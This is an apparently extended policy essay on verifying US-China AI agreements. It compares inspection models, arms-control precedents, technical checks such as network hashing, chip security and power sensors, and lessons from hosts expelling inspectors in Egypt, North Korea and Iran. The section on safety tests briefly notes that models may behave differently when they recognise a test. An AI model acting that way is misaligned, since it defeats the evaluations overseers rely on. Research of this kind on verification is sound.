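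This would not be mutual inspection for France, because American and Chinese officials could block a French training run, while French officials could not block runs in the US or China. The US and China could also block each other's runs for commercial advantage. Scher and colleagues want very little new training to take place, so a deadlock would do little to undermine their goal. In an agreement meant to let development continue under supervision, a deadlock could stop the development the agreement was supposed to allow.

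### What 99 verification mechanisms can tell us

Two teams at a two-day research sprint in April 2026 used a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Both analysed the same 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, although one team counted 33 treaties and the other 31. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements were party-on-party. The rest of the table comes from the paper's percentages for multilateral agreements.

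| Type of agreement | Party-on-party | Institutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |

About 47% of the multilateral mechanisms use institutional inspectors, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues call a strong precedent for using them in a multilateral AI treaty. In slightly more than half, however, the parties inspect each other. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, lets several members send observers to one another's stations.

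Other figures more clearly support using an institution. Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer from this that credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. A simpler explanation may be that two rivals with regular inspection rights have less need of a formal challenge procedure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other.

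All ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment in the dataset are bilateral. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest that protecting national technical means in a multilateral AI treaty would be new and useful. It might not be entirely new, because Scher and colleagues find similar wording in the 1996 multilateral nuclear test ban, which has never entered into force.

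These figures count the mechanisms that negotiators wrote into treaties. A mechanism that was never used counts as much as one that inspectors used every week, so the figures cannot show which ones worked. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so the 99 cases provide less evidence than 99 independent ones would. The sample also ends in 2015, before the INF Treaty collapsed.

A count of inspection mechanisms also omits failed negotiations. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, the category that required intrusive verification. When states cannot agree on inspectors, they may settle for a narrower treaty that needs none, and the count will not include what they gave up.

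The two teams drew different near-term advice from the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built multilateral inspectorate and consider bilateral exchanges insufficient. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments while preparing for an international inspectorate later. Much of the difference arises because Andersson Sundén and colleagues assume that a multilateral treaty exists and set aside whether the US and China would sign one, while Chennery and colleagues ask what to do before there is a treaty.

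*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by a team from the US, China and Europe, proposes turning broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. It treats oversight, technical proof and infrastructure as complementary bases for verification. Starting with the claims seems sensible, because the right inspector depends on the claim. Two governments might count chips at each other's largest sites, for example, but prefer an outside body to judge whether a company's safety tests were adequate. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, but acknowledges that existing mechanisms vary in maturity.

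Practical steps remain modest. The Institute for Progress has urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Mutual inspection has proved difficult even between companies in the same country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

### Where the two positions part

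Supporters of mutual inspection can argue that consent would last longer, because a government that expelled its rival's inspectors would probably lose the ability to inspect the rival. Under an international inspectorate, a government might obstruct inspections at home and still read the reports on everyone else. But a bilateral agreement ends when either side leaves, whereas an international inspectorate can continue after a member leaves.

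Chennery and colleagues found that treaties tended to give institutional inspectors broader access to areas, while inspections by the parties themselves concentrated on particular items. An AI monitor would need both kinds of access, because it would have to search a site for undeclared data halls and examine individual racks and their records.

It is harder to predict which inspector would report more candidly. An international secretariat would have to choose between access and credibility, as peace operations do. A rival government has less reason to soften its findings, but it may exaggerate a violation, or keep quiet about one to protect an intelligence source or a trade deal.

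The US and China also have good reason to worry about protecting their secrets. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition and accusations of AI theft. Each country would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. An inspectorate could keep inspectors from rival countries away from the most sensitive sites, but its files would hold many countries' secrets in one place. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a French company's secrets could reach both the US and Chinese governments.

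The best choice of inspector may change over time as more countries need inspecting. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years, so sites in many more countries could matter and mutual inspection would become harder to organise.

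Under both models, the US or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let each country veto a challenge inspection there. The automatic trigger proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would remove the need for an accusation, but both countries would first have to accept it in the treaty, and either could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

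## Whether technical proof can replace trust in inspectors

Rival governments will suspect inspectors of bias or spying, whoever employs them. Some researchers therefore want machines to do most of the checking. If both sides can examine the equipment and mathematics behind a finding, it matters less who the inspectors are and whom they work for.

### Proof before trust

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should start by building "the technical machinery that diminishes [the] necessity" of trust, rather than follow the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate on AI afterwards. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that from China, tests based on US companies' closed models look inseparable from those companies' interests. From the US, a safety pledge that no outsider can check offers little reassurance.

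Amodo, a British engineering firm that makes such machinery, has a similar aim. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes making claims about AI "provable, rather than trusting assertions and documentation". A company might, for example, prove that it uses certain chips only to run finished models and not to train new ones, or that the model in service is the one that passed an agreed test.

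The most detailed case for technical verification comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread a training run over many small sites and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. It also suggests a possible answer to "Who watches the watchers?" Several competent parties could check one another's tools as well as one another's compliance.

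*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could verify compliance if fully developed. But three of the six depend on people, and Amodo also wants to combine its devices with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Dong calls it naive to expect verification to take politics out of technology. So proponents of technical verification want to reduce how much governments must take on trust, but don't expect to eliminate the need for it.

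### How the checking would work

Harack and colleagues outline a scheme based on network equipment, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to carry it out. Suppose an operator declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions.

Inspectors would first visit the site to count the chips, check for tampering and install cameras that show whether any chips leave. States could start on this almost immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

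Engineers would then fit a device to every cable that connects the data centre's computers to the outside world. The device turns the passing traffic into hashes, which are short strings of characters. The same data always produce the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data. Only the hashes go to the other side, as light through a glass fibre. A simple splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Each side relies on its own processors and watches the other's, so they don't need to agree on a processor that both trust.

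The operator keeps the full records behind the hashes, with a log of the model and software that produced them. Because the other side already holds the hashes, which cryptographers call a commitment, the operator cannot secretly change a record later.

From time to time the other side picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching records to a mutually verified data centre, which the parties built and guard together and where neither can read the other's data. Computers there check that the records match the hashes, rerun the computations and compare the answers. Only the result of this comparison leaves the data centre. The customers' data and the model's weights, the numbers a training run produces, stay inside.

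The number of checks depends on how small a lie the parties want to catch. If a fraction p of the records is false, then the chance that k random checks hit at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records makes no difference, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But if only one record in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to 27%.

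The second run also has to give the same answer as the first. Tiny rounding differences can make a model's text vary slightly between runs, which would make an honest operator appear dishonest. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues point to software released in 2026 by the Chinese company DeepSeek that lets one of the company's leading models reproduce its results exactly, apparently with little loss of speed.

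Hashing the traffic does not directly stop an operator from computing something in secret, but it makes it harder to get the results out. The parties would therefore also do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verified records account for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain. With each chip performing 10^15 operations per second at 40% use, as in the earlier example, that is enough for about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half of the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The unexplained time from three such months would be enough to exceed the limit, so the monitor would have to keep a running total.

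### Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

Harack and colleagues also describe a version that uses security features inside the AI chips. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The data arrive encrypted, and the chip signs a statement about which program it ran. One government could use this to test another's model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions.

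Some leading AI chips already have this feature, so states could introduce it fairly quickly. It usually slows computation only modestly, since most of the extra work is encrypting data on the way in and out. Replacing hardware may be a bigger burden, as Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. The signed statements are also reliable only if the key inside the chip stays secret. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, published in March 2026, cautions that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

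A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than a sealed chip, to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could in principle prove that a particular model came from a training run below the legal limit without showing anyone the model, the code or the data. Such a proof is quick to check, but producing one takes many times more computing than the original task, which makes it impractical for a large training run.

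Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing weights or data. It can do this for modest computations, but a treaty would need it for the largest ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, including cryptographic proof of training and chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

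### The six layers

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Their six layers would catch different things:

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Work that appears in a chip's own log but not in the operator's declaration | The other side may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
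| Network taps | Data passing between chips that do not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Chip use that the declared work does not explain | The analysis probably needs a separate set of trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including a secret site | A few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
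| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Other governments cannot easily check the evidence |

The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore rely on human sources and visiting inspectors, even though the technology is meant to reduce the need to trust them.

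The six layers are also less independent than they look, because a host government that ends its cooperation can remove four of them on the same day. It can stop the interviews, disconnect the taps and sensors, and refuse to hand over the chips' logs. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If the layers fail independently, all six together miss one violation in 64, while the two that remain, whistleblowers and intelligence, miss one in four.

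### What exists in late 2026

The newest test result is encouraging, though the experiment was small. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its electric current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, then tested whether it could detect when the chip did anything else. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of AI training that he had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

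Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of AI training, and some did much worse against disguises that were not in those examples. Kimpson's approach avoids that weakness, but he did not test it against an operator who studies the detector and adapts. The AI model on his chip had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size.

Larger trials are under way. Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs computations on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

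Nobody has yet built the network device that Cankaya and colleagues describe. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They say that commercial network equipment already works at such speeds, and that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to release its first hardware design in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. The mutually verified data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", is still a proposal.

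In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton (2026) estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification and that the world has spent less than £15 million on it. Milton runs Amodo and openly has an interest in more funding, but even if the true figures were ten times higher, the spending would be trivial next to the cost of one large data centre. More money might make the five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues achievable. But Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the researchers involved reached no clear consensus on whether finished tools would change what governments do.

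### What people would still have to do

All these schemes need somebody at the site. Harack and colleagues assume that the parties inspect all the hardware together and then monitor it continuously. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards or cameras watch the building, because a single cable that bypasses their device would defeat it. Ansari argues that governance hardware only has to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than prevent it. That standard is more realistic, but a broken seal is useful only if an inspector comes to look at it, and the host can refuse the visit.

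With Kimpson's sensor, much can depend on one such visit. The detector needs a recording of permitted work from the operator's own chips. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the detector usually sounds constant false alarms and they notice the mistake. If the operator manages to run training during the recording, the detector may later miss hidden training, and inspectors would see no sign of a problem. The inspectors who supervise the initial recording therefore have to be competent and honest, and both governments have to believe that they were.

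Equipment at declared sites also cannot find undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. According to the paper, further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

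At the rate in the earlier example, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to conceal them.

Remote tracking of chips would help narrow the search. A chip can answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers this affordable for enforcing US export controls but finds "significant shortcomings". It recommends physical inspections to follow up leads and a trusted third party to run the servers. Enforcing export controls at least offers practice, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that later AI agreements could use the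 same methods.

Somebody also has to judge the alarms. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data for a reliable rate, but if that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, the site would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A sensible monitor would react only when many chips behaved suspiciously together, as they would in a large training run. Somebody would still have to decide how many chips should trigger a response, investigate the cases just above that threshold and judge whether the operator's explanation was good enough. One political choice states would face, according to Harack and colleagues, is whether to accept purely automated checks or call in human judgement when the result is ambiguous.

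Safety tests need even more judgement. Confidential computing can show that a company tested the same model it later released, but not that the test was any good. MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and Dong adds that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What would change for a monitor

For routine findings, technical proof could nearly remove the pressure to soften reports, a problem that peace operations face. When a host objects to a patrol report, headquarters can delay it or tone it down. If both sides receive the result of a re-run at the same moment, there is no draft to negotiate over. Proof could also settle who chooses the targets. Cankaya and colleagues have each side commit to a secret number before either reveals its own, then combine the two numbers so that neither side controls the outcome. The two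 sides could use the same method in the draw for the twelve inspections in the earlier example.

Technical monitoring would reduce disputes over access. Inspectors would come to install, repair and examine equipment and would have little reason to read a company's code, which would weaken the host's excuse that they are spies. The monitor would notice an interrupted signal within seconds but would still have to work out why it stopped, and hardware in large clusters fails often. At the rate Meta recorded in one long training run, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five unexpected failures a day, so a host that deliberately cut the signal for an hour could plausibly blame a fault. Narrow-purpose devices might also slow mandate creep, because each new task could require new equipment that both sides would have to vet.

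Governments would have to place much of their remaining trust in the chip factories. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A government that relied on a chip's own log would therefore be trusting the chip's designer and manufacturer, which might be American, Taiwanese or Chinese. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find that no single technique gives sufficient protection, and suggest that neutral third-party authorities could help to verify production. These authorities would in effect be another inspectorate, which would need access and whose staff could be accused of bias. Monitoring devices separate from the chip are easier to trust, because the parties can build simple ones together in older factories.

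The mutually verified data centre would also have to be on some state's territory. That state would become another host, able to cut the power or turn away the other side's guards at the site where disputes about every other site would be decided. Harack and colleagues recognise that the data centre's location would affect how governments judge the risk of one party leaving the agreement.

Even a perfect technical proof can replace trust only for governments that are able to check it. The United States and China have the cryptographers and chip engineers to examine each other's devices, but most governments do not, so they would have to rely on others' word as much as they do with ordinary inspections.

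## What happens when a host withdraws consent

Network taps, cameras and visiting inspectors work only as long as the host allows them. Hosts have repeatedly changed their minds about UN missions. Sebastián and Gorur (2018), in *U.N. Peacekeeping & Host-State Consent*, a Stimson Center study, observe that host governments are the only parties to a conflict that have ever made a UN mission leave by withdrawing consent.

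### Egypt in 1967

The best-known case is the UN Emergency Force in Egypt. In November 1956, as its first troops were arriving, Secretary-General Hammarskjöld went to Cairo for three days of talks with President Gamal Abdel Nasser and his foreign minister. They agreed on a text, but Hammarskjöld reported to the General Assembly that there had been time to discuss only questions of principle.

In what UN officials later called the good faith agreement, Egypt declared that when using its sovereign rights over the UN force, it would be guided in good faith by its acceptance of the General Assembly resolution that set up the force. The UN said it was willing to keep the force in place until its task was complete. The agreement did not define when the task would be complete or who would decide.

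The border stayed mostly quiet for ten years. The force was stationed only on the Egyptian side because Israel refused to have it on Israeli territory, so its presence depended on Egypt's consent alone.

On 16 May 1967, during a crisis between Israel and its Arab neighbours, an Egyptian general asked the force's commander to pull his troops back from the border. U Thant, who had succeeded Hammarskjöld, would not accept a partial withdrawal. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode quotes him telling Egypt that if it formally asked the force to go, he would order all the troops out of Gaza and Sinai and inform the General Assembly at the same time. Egypt's foreign minister cabled the request on 18 May. U Thant agreed, and on 19 May the force lowered the UN flag in Gaza and stopped work. Three days later Nasser closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had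 long said it would treat as an act of war. The war began on 5 June, eighteen days after the cable.

U Thant defended himself on legal and practical grounds. The United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* gives his legal argument that the force's presence was based on Egypt's consent and had no basis once Egypt withdrew it. He added that he had consulted the force's Advisory Committee of member states on 18 May. The committee had the right to request a General Assembly meeting but did not do so. The United Nations' *Withdrawal of the UNEF from the United Arab Republic*, which uses Egypt's official name at the time, gives his practical argument. He argued that Egypt had every right to move its army up to the line, and that once it had done so, the force had no buffer left to keep, even before the formal request reached him.

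U Thant's critics could soon quote Hammarskjöld's (1957) *Aide Memoire*, which he wrote nine months after the Cairo talks to record his own understanding of them. JTA's *Secret document on U.N. forces in Egypt reveals withdrawal was premature* described the memo as proof of a private deal under which Nasser would not order the force out until both sides agreed that it had finished its work. The Egyptian delegation answered that its government had never known of the memo and was not bound by it, according to JTA's *Thant mum on the document; Egyptians claim lack of knowledge*.

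The memo is weaker evidence than the critics thought, because Hammarskjöld did not suggest in it that the force could stay if Egypt insisted that it leave. He accepted that Egypt had the right to end its consent, and asked only whether that right could and should be limited. He answered that if Egypt asked the force to leave, the matter would go at once to the General Assembly. If the Assembly found the task unfinished and Egypt still insisted, Egypt would be breaking its agreement with the UN.

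U Thant was probably right that he could not have kept the force in Egypt. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied nearly half the troops, were ready to take theirs home. But he could have insisted on a debate in the General Assembly, which would have forced Egypt to defend its request for withdrawal in public and might have gained a week or two. It is unclear whether that would have prevented the war.

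### Inspectors with a treaty behind them

Egypt broke no treaty by asking the force to leave, but a state that shuts out nuclear inspectors usually does, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the IAEA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes this as a trade in which states accept the agency's safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Two states have since tested how well this legal duty protects inspectors.

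North Korea first tried to leave the NPT in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, provided it gives three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. North Korea gave notice, negotiated with the United States, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

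In late 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the consortium that supplied the oil stopped its shipments. North Korea broke the agency's seals, covered its cameras and ordered out the inspectors, who left on 31 December. Ten days later the government announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Rost cites this exit to demonstrate the 90-day rule, but it also shows how a state can avoid serving the 90 days. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. It let inspectors back into Yongbyon in 2007 under another fuel deal, and expelled them again in April 2009.

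Iran has stayed in the treaty but reduced access step by step. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment and extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped the extra monitoring in 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's cameras and other equipment. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency had lost its unbroken record ("continuity of knowledge") of how many centrifuges Iran had made and would never be able to restore it.

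The larger break came in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA (Washington Examiner, *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*). The IAEA responded in a June 2026 report that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances" (quoted in The Korea Times, 2026). That may well be legally correct, but inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites.

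Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that, as a result, the IAEA cannot verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency would normally check such material every month, so by November 2026 it had missed about seventeen checks in a row. Its inspectors were due to make their first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

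Iran has still allowed some inspections. Israel National News reported that by February 2026 it had admitted inspectors at least once to all of its undamaged facilities except a power plant under construction. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal to end a second round of fighting, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. But Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In the quarter before the agency's November board meeting, inspectors saw only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

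At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions permit, and that it cannot discuss monitoring while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to a summary by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

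The argument is self-serving, since Iran had been cutting back access for years before anyone bombed it, but it still matters for an AI monitor. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lists disrupting forbidden AI projects as a means of enforcement, so a state that registered its data centres would also be telling potential attackers where they are. If another party did attack a registered site, the monitor could expect to lose access to the rest.

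Formal exit is still under discussion in Tehran. In September 2026 one member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to leave the NPT. A colleague on the national security committee replied that Iran would follow senior officials' guidance and stay, and that it should leave only once it had a weapon, because even debating withdrawal could bring it new harm (Vetogate (2026), an Egyptian news site, reported both). Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) shows that the idea was still under discussion in November. The colleague's reasoning points to a weakness in exit clauses. If announcing an exit does a host more harm than quietly refusing access does, the host will refuse access and never give notice.

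### Grades of consent

Sebastián and Gorur break a host's consent into three elements: the host accepts the mission's presence, accepts its mandate, and is committed to the political process the mission supports. They grade consent by how many of the three are present, arguing that the formal yes-or-no distinction hides most of what matters.

| Grade | Presence | Mandate | Political process | Example |
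|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Accepted | Accepted | Committed | Central African Republic |
| Weak | Accepted | Uncertain | Uncertain | Côte d'Ivoire under President Gbagbo |
| Compromised | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | Chad |

The examples suggest that consent lasts while the host needs the mission. The government of the Central African Republic relied on outsiders to keep the state from collapsing, and it kept cooperating fairly well even after relations cooled following elections in 2015. Laurent Gbagbo, the president of Côte d'Ivoire, wanted peacekeepers between his army and the rebels but saw the peace accord they were there to support as an affront to his authority. In 2007 he made his own deal with the rebels and sidelined the UN. Chad's president, Idriss Déby, asked for an international force after rebels attacked his capital in 2006. By the time the UN had a plan, he was stronger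 and accepted only a limited mission, which he later had closed.

Consent to an AI monitor might weaken in the same way. A state that trails in AI has good reason to accept limits on large training runs, because they slow the leader. If it catches up, or finds a way to train strong models below the limit, it will have less use for the monitor. Negotiators could work out what each party would lose if the monitor left, and do so again every year, because the answer may change soon after signing.

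### Governments and companies

UN doctrine also distinguishes strategic consent, given by the main parties to the conflict, from local consent, given by whoever controls the area where the mission works. Strategic consent entitles peacekeepers to act locally without asking again, but a commander at a checkpoint may still turn them back. *Host-Country Consent in UN Peacekeeping* (Gregory and Sharland, 2023) uses "local consent" to mean acceptance by the population, and warns that a government can exploit local hostility to undermine a mission it no longer wants.

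For an AI monitor, the government would give strategic consent and the company would give local consent. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with only local consent. It tests advanced models before release, but Rost points out that companies grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time. The institute cannot compel disclosure or block a release. If a company refuses access, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public.

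A government can close that gap with a law that makes access a condition of operating a large data centre. A company that then shut out inspectors would face its own state's courts and police. It might still try to move its training to a country outside the agreement, so the law would also have to cover companies' computing abroad.

A peacekeeping mission has no such remedy if the host government itself withdraws consent. The nearest thing to an exception is Côte d'Ivoire. President Laurent Gbagbo lost the 2010 election, but a council he controlled tried to reverse the result. The head of the UN mission, whose job included certifying the vote, recognised his opponent, Alassane Ouattara. Gbagbo demanded that the mission leave, his forces blocked its supplies and his supporters attacked its troops. The mission stayed because other governments recognised Ouattara as president, so Gbagbo's demand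 no longer counted as the state's. An AI monitoring body cannot count on a host government having a recognised rival. Mali's government had none when it told the UN mission to leave in 2023, and the mission withdrew.

### Fixes that have been tried

The good-faith understanding in Egypt did not prevent or slow the force's exit. Operations ended three days after the first request. The ten quiet years before that are weak evidence that the understanding worked, since Nasser wanted the force there for most of that time.

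A fuller written agreement might do better, and both Stimson studies recommend one. Sebastián and Gorur propose a compact between the Security Council and the host, similar to the agreements in the UN's 2026 review, to be signed before the mission deploys if possible. Gregory and Sharland want a memorandum before the first mandate that confirms the parties' consent and records the mission's purpose, intended duration and possible priority tasks. The UN tried a compact in the Central African Republic, but only after the mission had deployed. Little of it had been carried out by 2018, because the government lacked capacity, there were many armed groups to negotiate with, and the Council took little part. This case provides almost no evidence about whether an earlier agreement would keep a reluctant host to its commitments.

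Early negotiation can also weaken a mission's mandate. In 2007 Chad used the long talks over its mission to strip out political tasks, while France and other Council members scaled back their aims to win its agreement. An AI memorandum would be worth that risk if it settled what the Cairo text left open: when the monitor's task ends, who decides, and what happens to its equipment and records if a host pulls out. A host could break the agreement just as easily, but the breach would be easier to prove.

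Notice periods have done less than their drafters hoped. North Korea's first notice, in 1993, gave diplomats three months to find a deal. In 2003 the period was useless because the inspectors had left before the announcement and North Korea counted the days it had already served in 1993. An AI agreement could close both gaps by requiring inspections to continue until the last day and by making a suspended notice lapse, so that a state that changed its mind again would have to restart the period. The agreement could also treat a long refusal of access as notice of withdrawal, so that a host could not follow Iran's course without consequence. A determined government could still ignore the clause.

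Benefits have the best record of securing consent. Fuel oil and the promise of reactors helped to keep North Korea in the NPT and inspectors in Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002, and fuel brought the inspectors back in 2007. These benefits did not stop the alleged enrichment elsewhere, and North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks of the oil stopping in 2002. Threatening to withhold a benefit therefore works better than withholding it. Similarly, the UN sanctions that returned in September 2025 have not reopened Iran's bombed sites to inspectors. The plant that still receives inspectors, Bushehr, runs on Russian uranium, which may be why Iran still admits them, although the plant also escaped the bombing.

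### What an AI agreement could withhold

Scher and colleagues suggest attracting states with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, backed by sanctions. A state that left would lose some of these benefits faster than others. It would keep the chips it already had and lose only future deliveries, so that penalty would be real but gradual. If its rivals' largest training runs kept doubling every six months, a state that could match them on the day it left could manage runs only a quarter the size of theirs a year later.

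Shared compute is a better lever because its owner can cut it off within minutes. Suppose the members build a common data centre and each get a share of its capacity for medical research, public services and other permitted work. A member that expelled inspectors would lose its share the same day. The other members would have to trust the state hosting the data centre not to cut them off for other reasons.

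Either benefit would mean most to countries that cannot make advanced chips or afford many of them. It would mean least to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the leading chips, so other countries could deny the United States little computing power. The United States already restricts sales of the best chips to China, so an agreement would have to permit those sales before anyone could threaten to end them. If China then left, it would keep the chips it had already received.

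### What a warning would be worth

If the other parties cannot stop a host from leaving, they will at least want early warning. The IAEA checks highly enriched uranium monthly for this reason, basing the interval on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The corresponding interval for AI is very short. The site with 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the draft agreement's limit in about three days and could reach about thirty times that limit in 90 days.

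Three months' notice is thus useful only if the limits and the monitoring stay in force throughout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China resumed training on the day it gave notice while American companies waited out the 90 days, it could close roughly half of that gap. Knowing this, American companies would probably not wait, and the same notice period that gave diplomats time in 1993 could instead start a race.

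The most useful warning might be the monitor losing its ability to observe a site, since that could happen well before any letter of withdrawal. The parties could agree in advance on what each may do if the monitor can't observe a large site for, say, 48 hours and there is no accepted explanation. They could be allowed to demand a visit, suspend the site's share of common compute, and, after a week, resume training themselves. The time limits would need to allow for ordinary faults, but a government that took a month to decide on its response would be too late if the site needed only three days to break the agreement.

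A gap in monitoring would also be harder to repair than in the nuclear case. If Iran readmits inspectors, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the last verified figure. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after three months would have to rely on the operator's log, which the operator would have had time to falsify. By then any forbidden model could be running in another country.

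## How hosts control what monitors see

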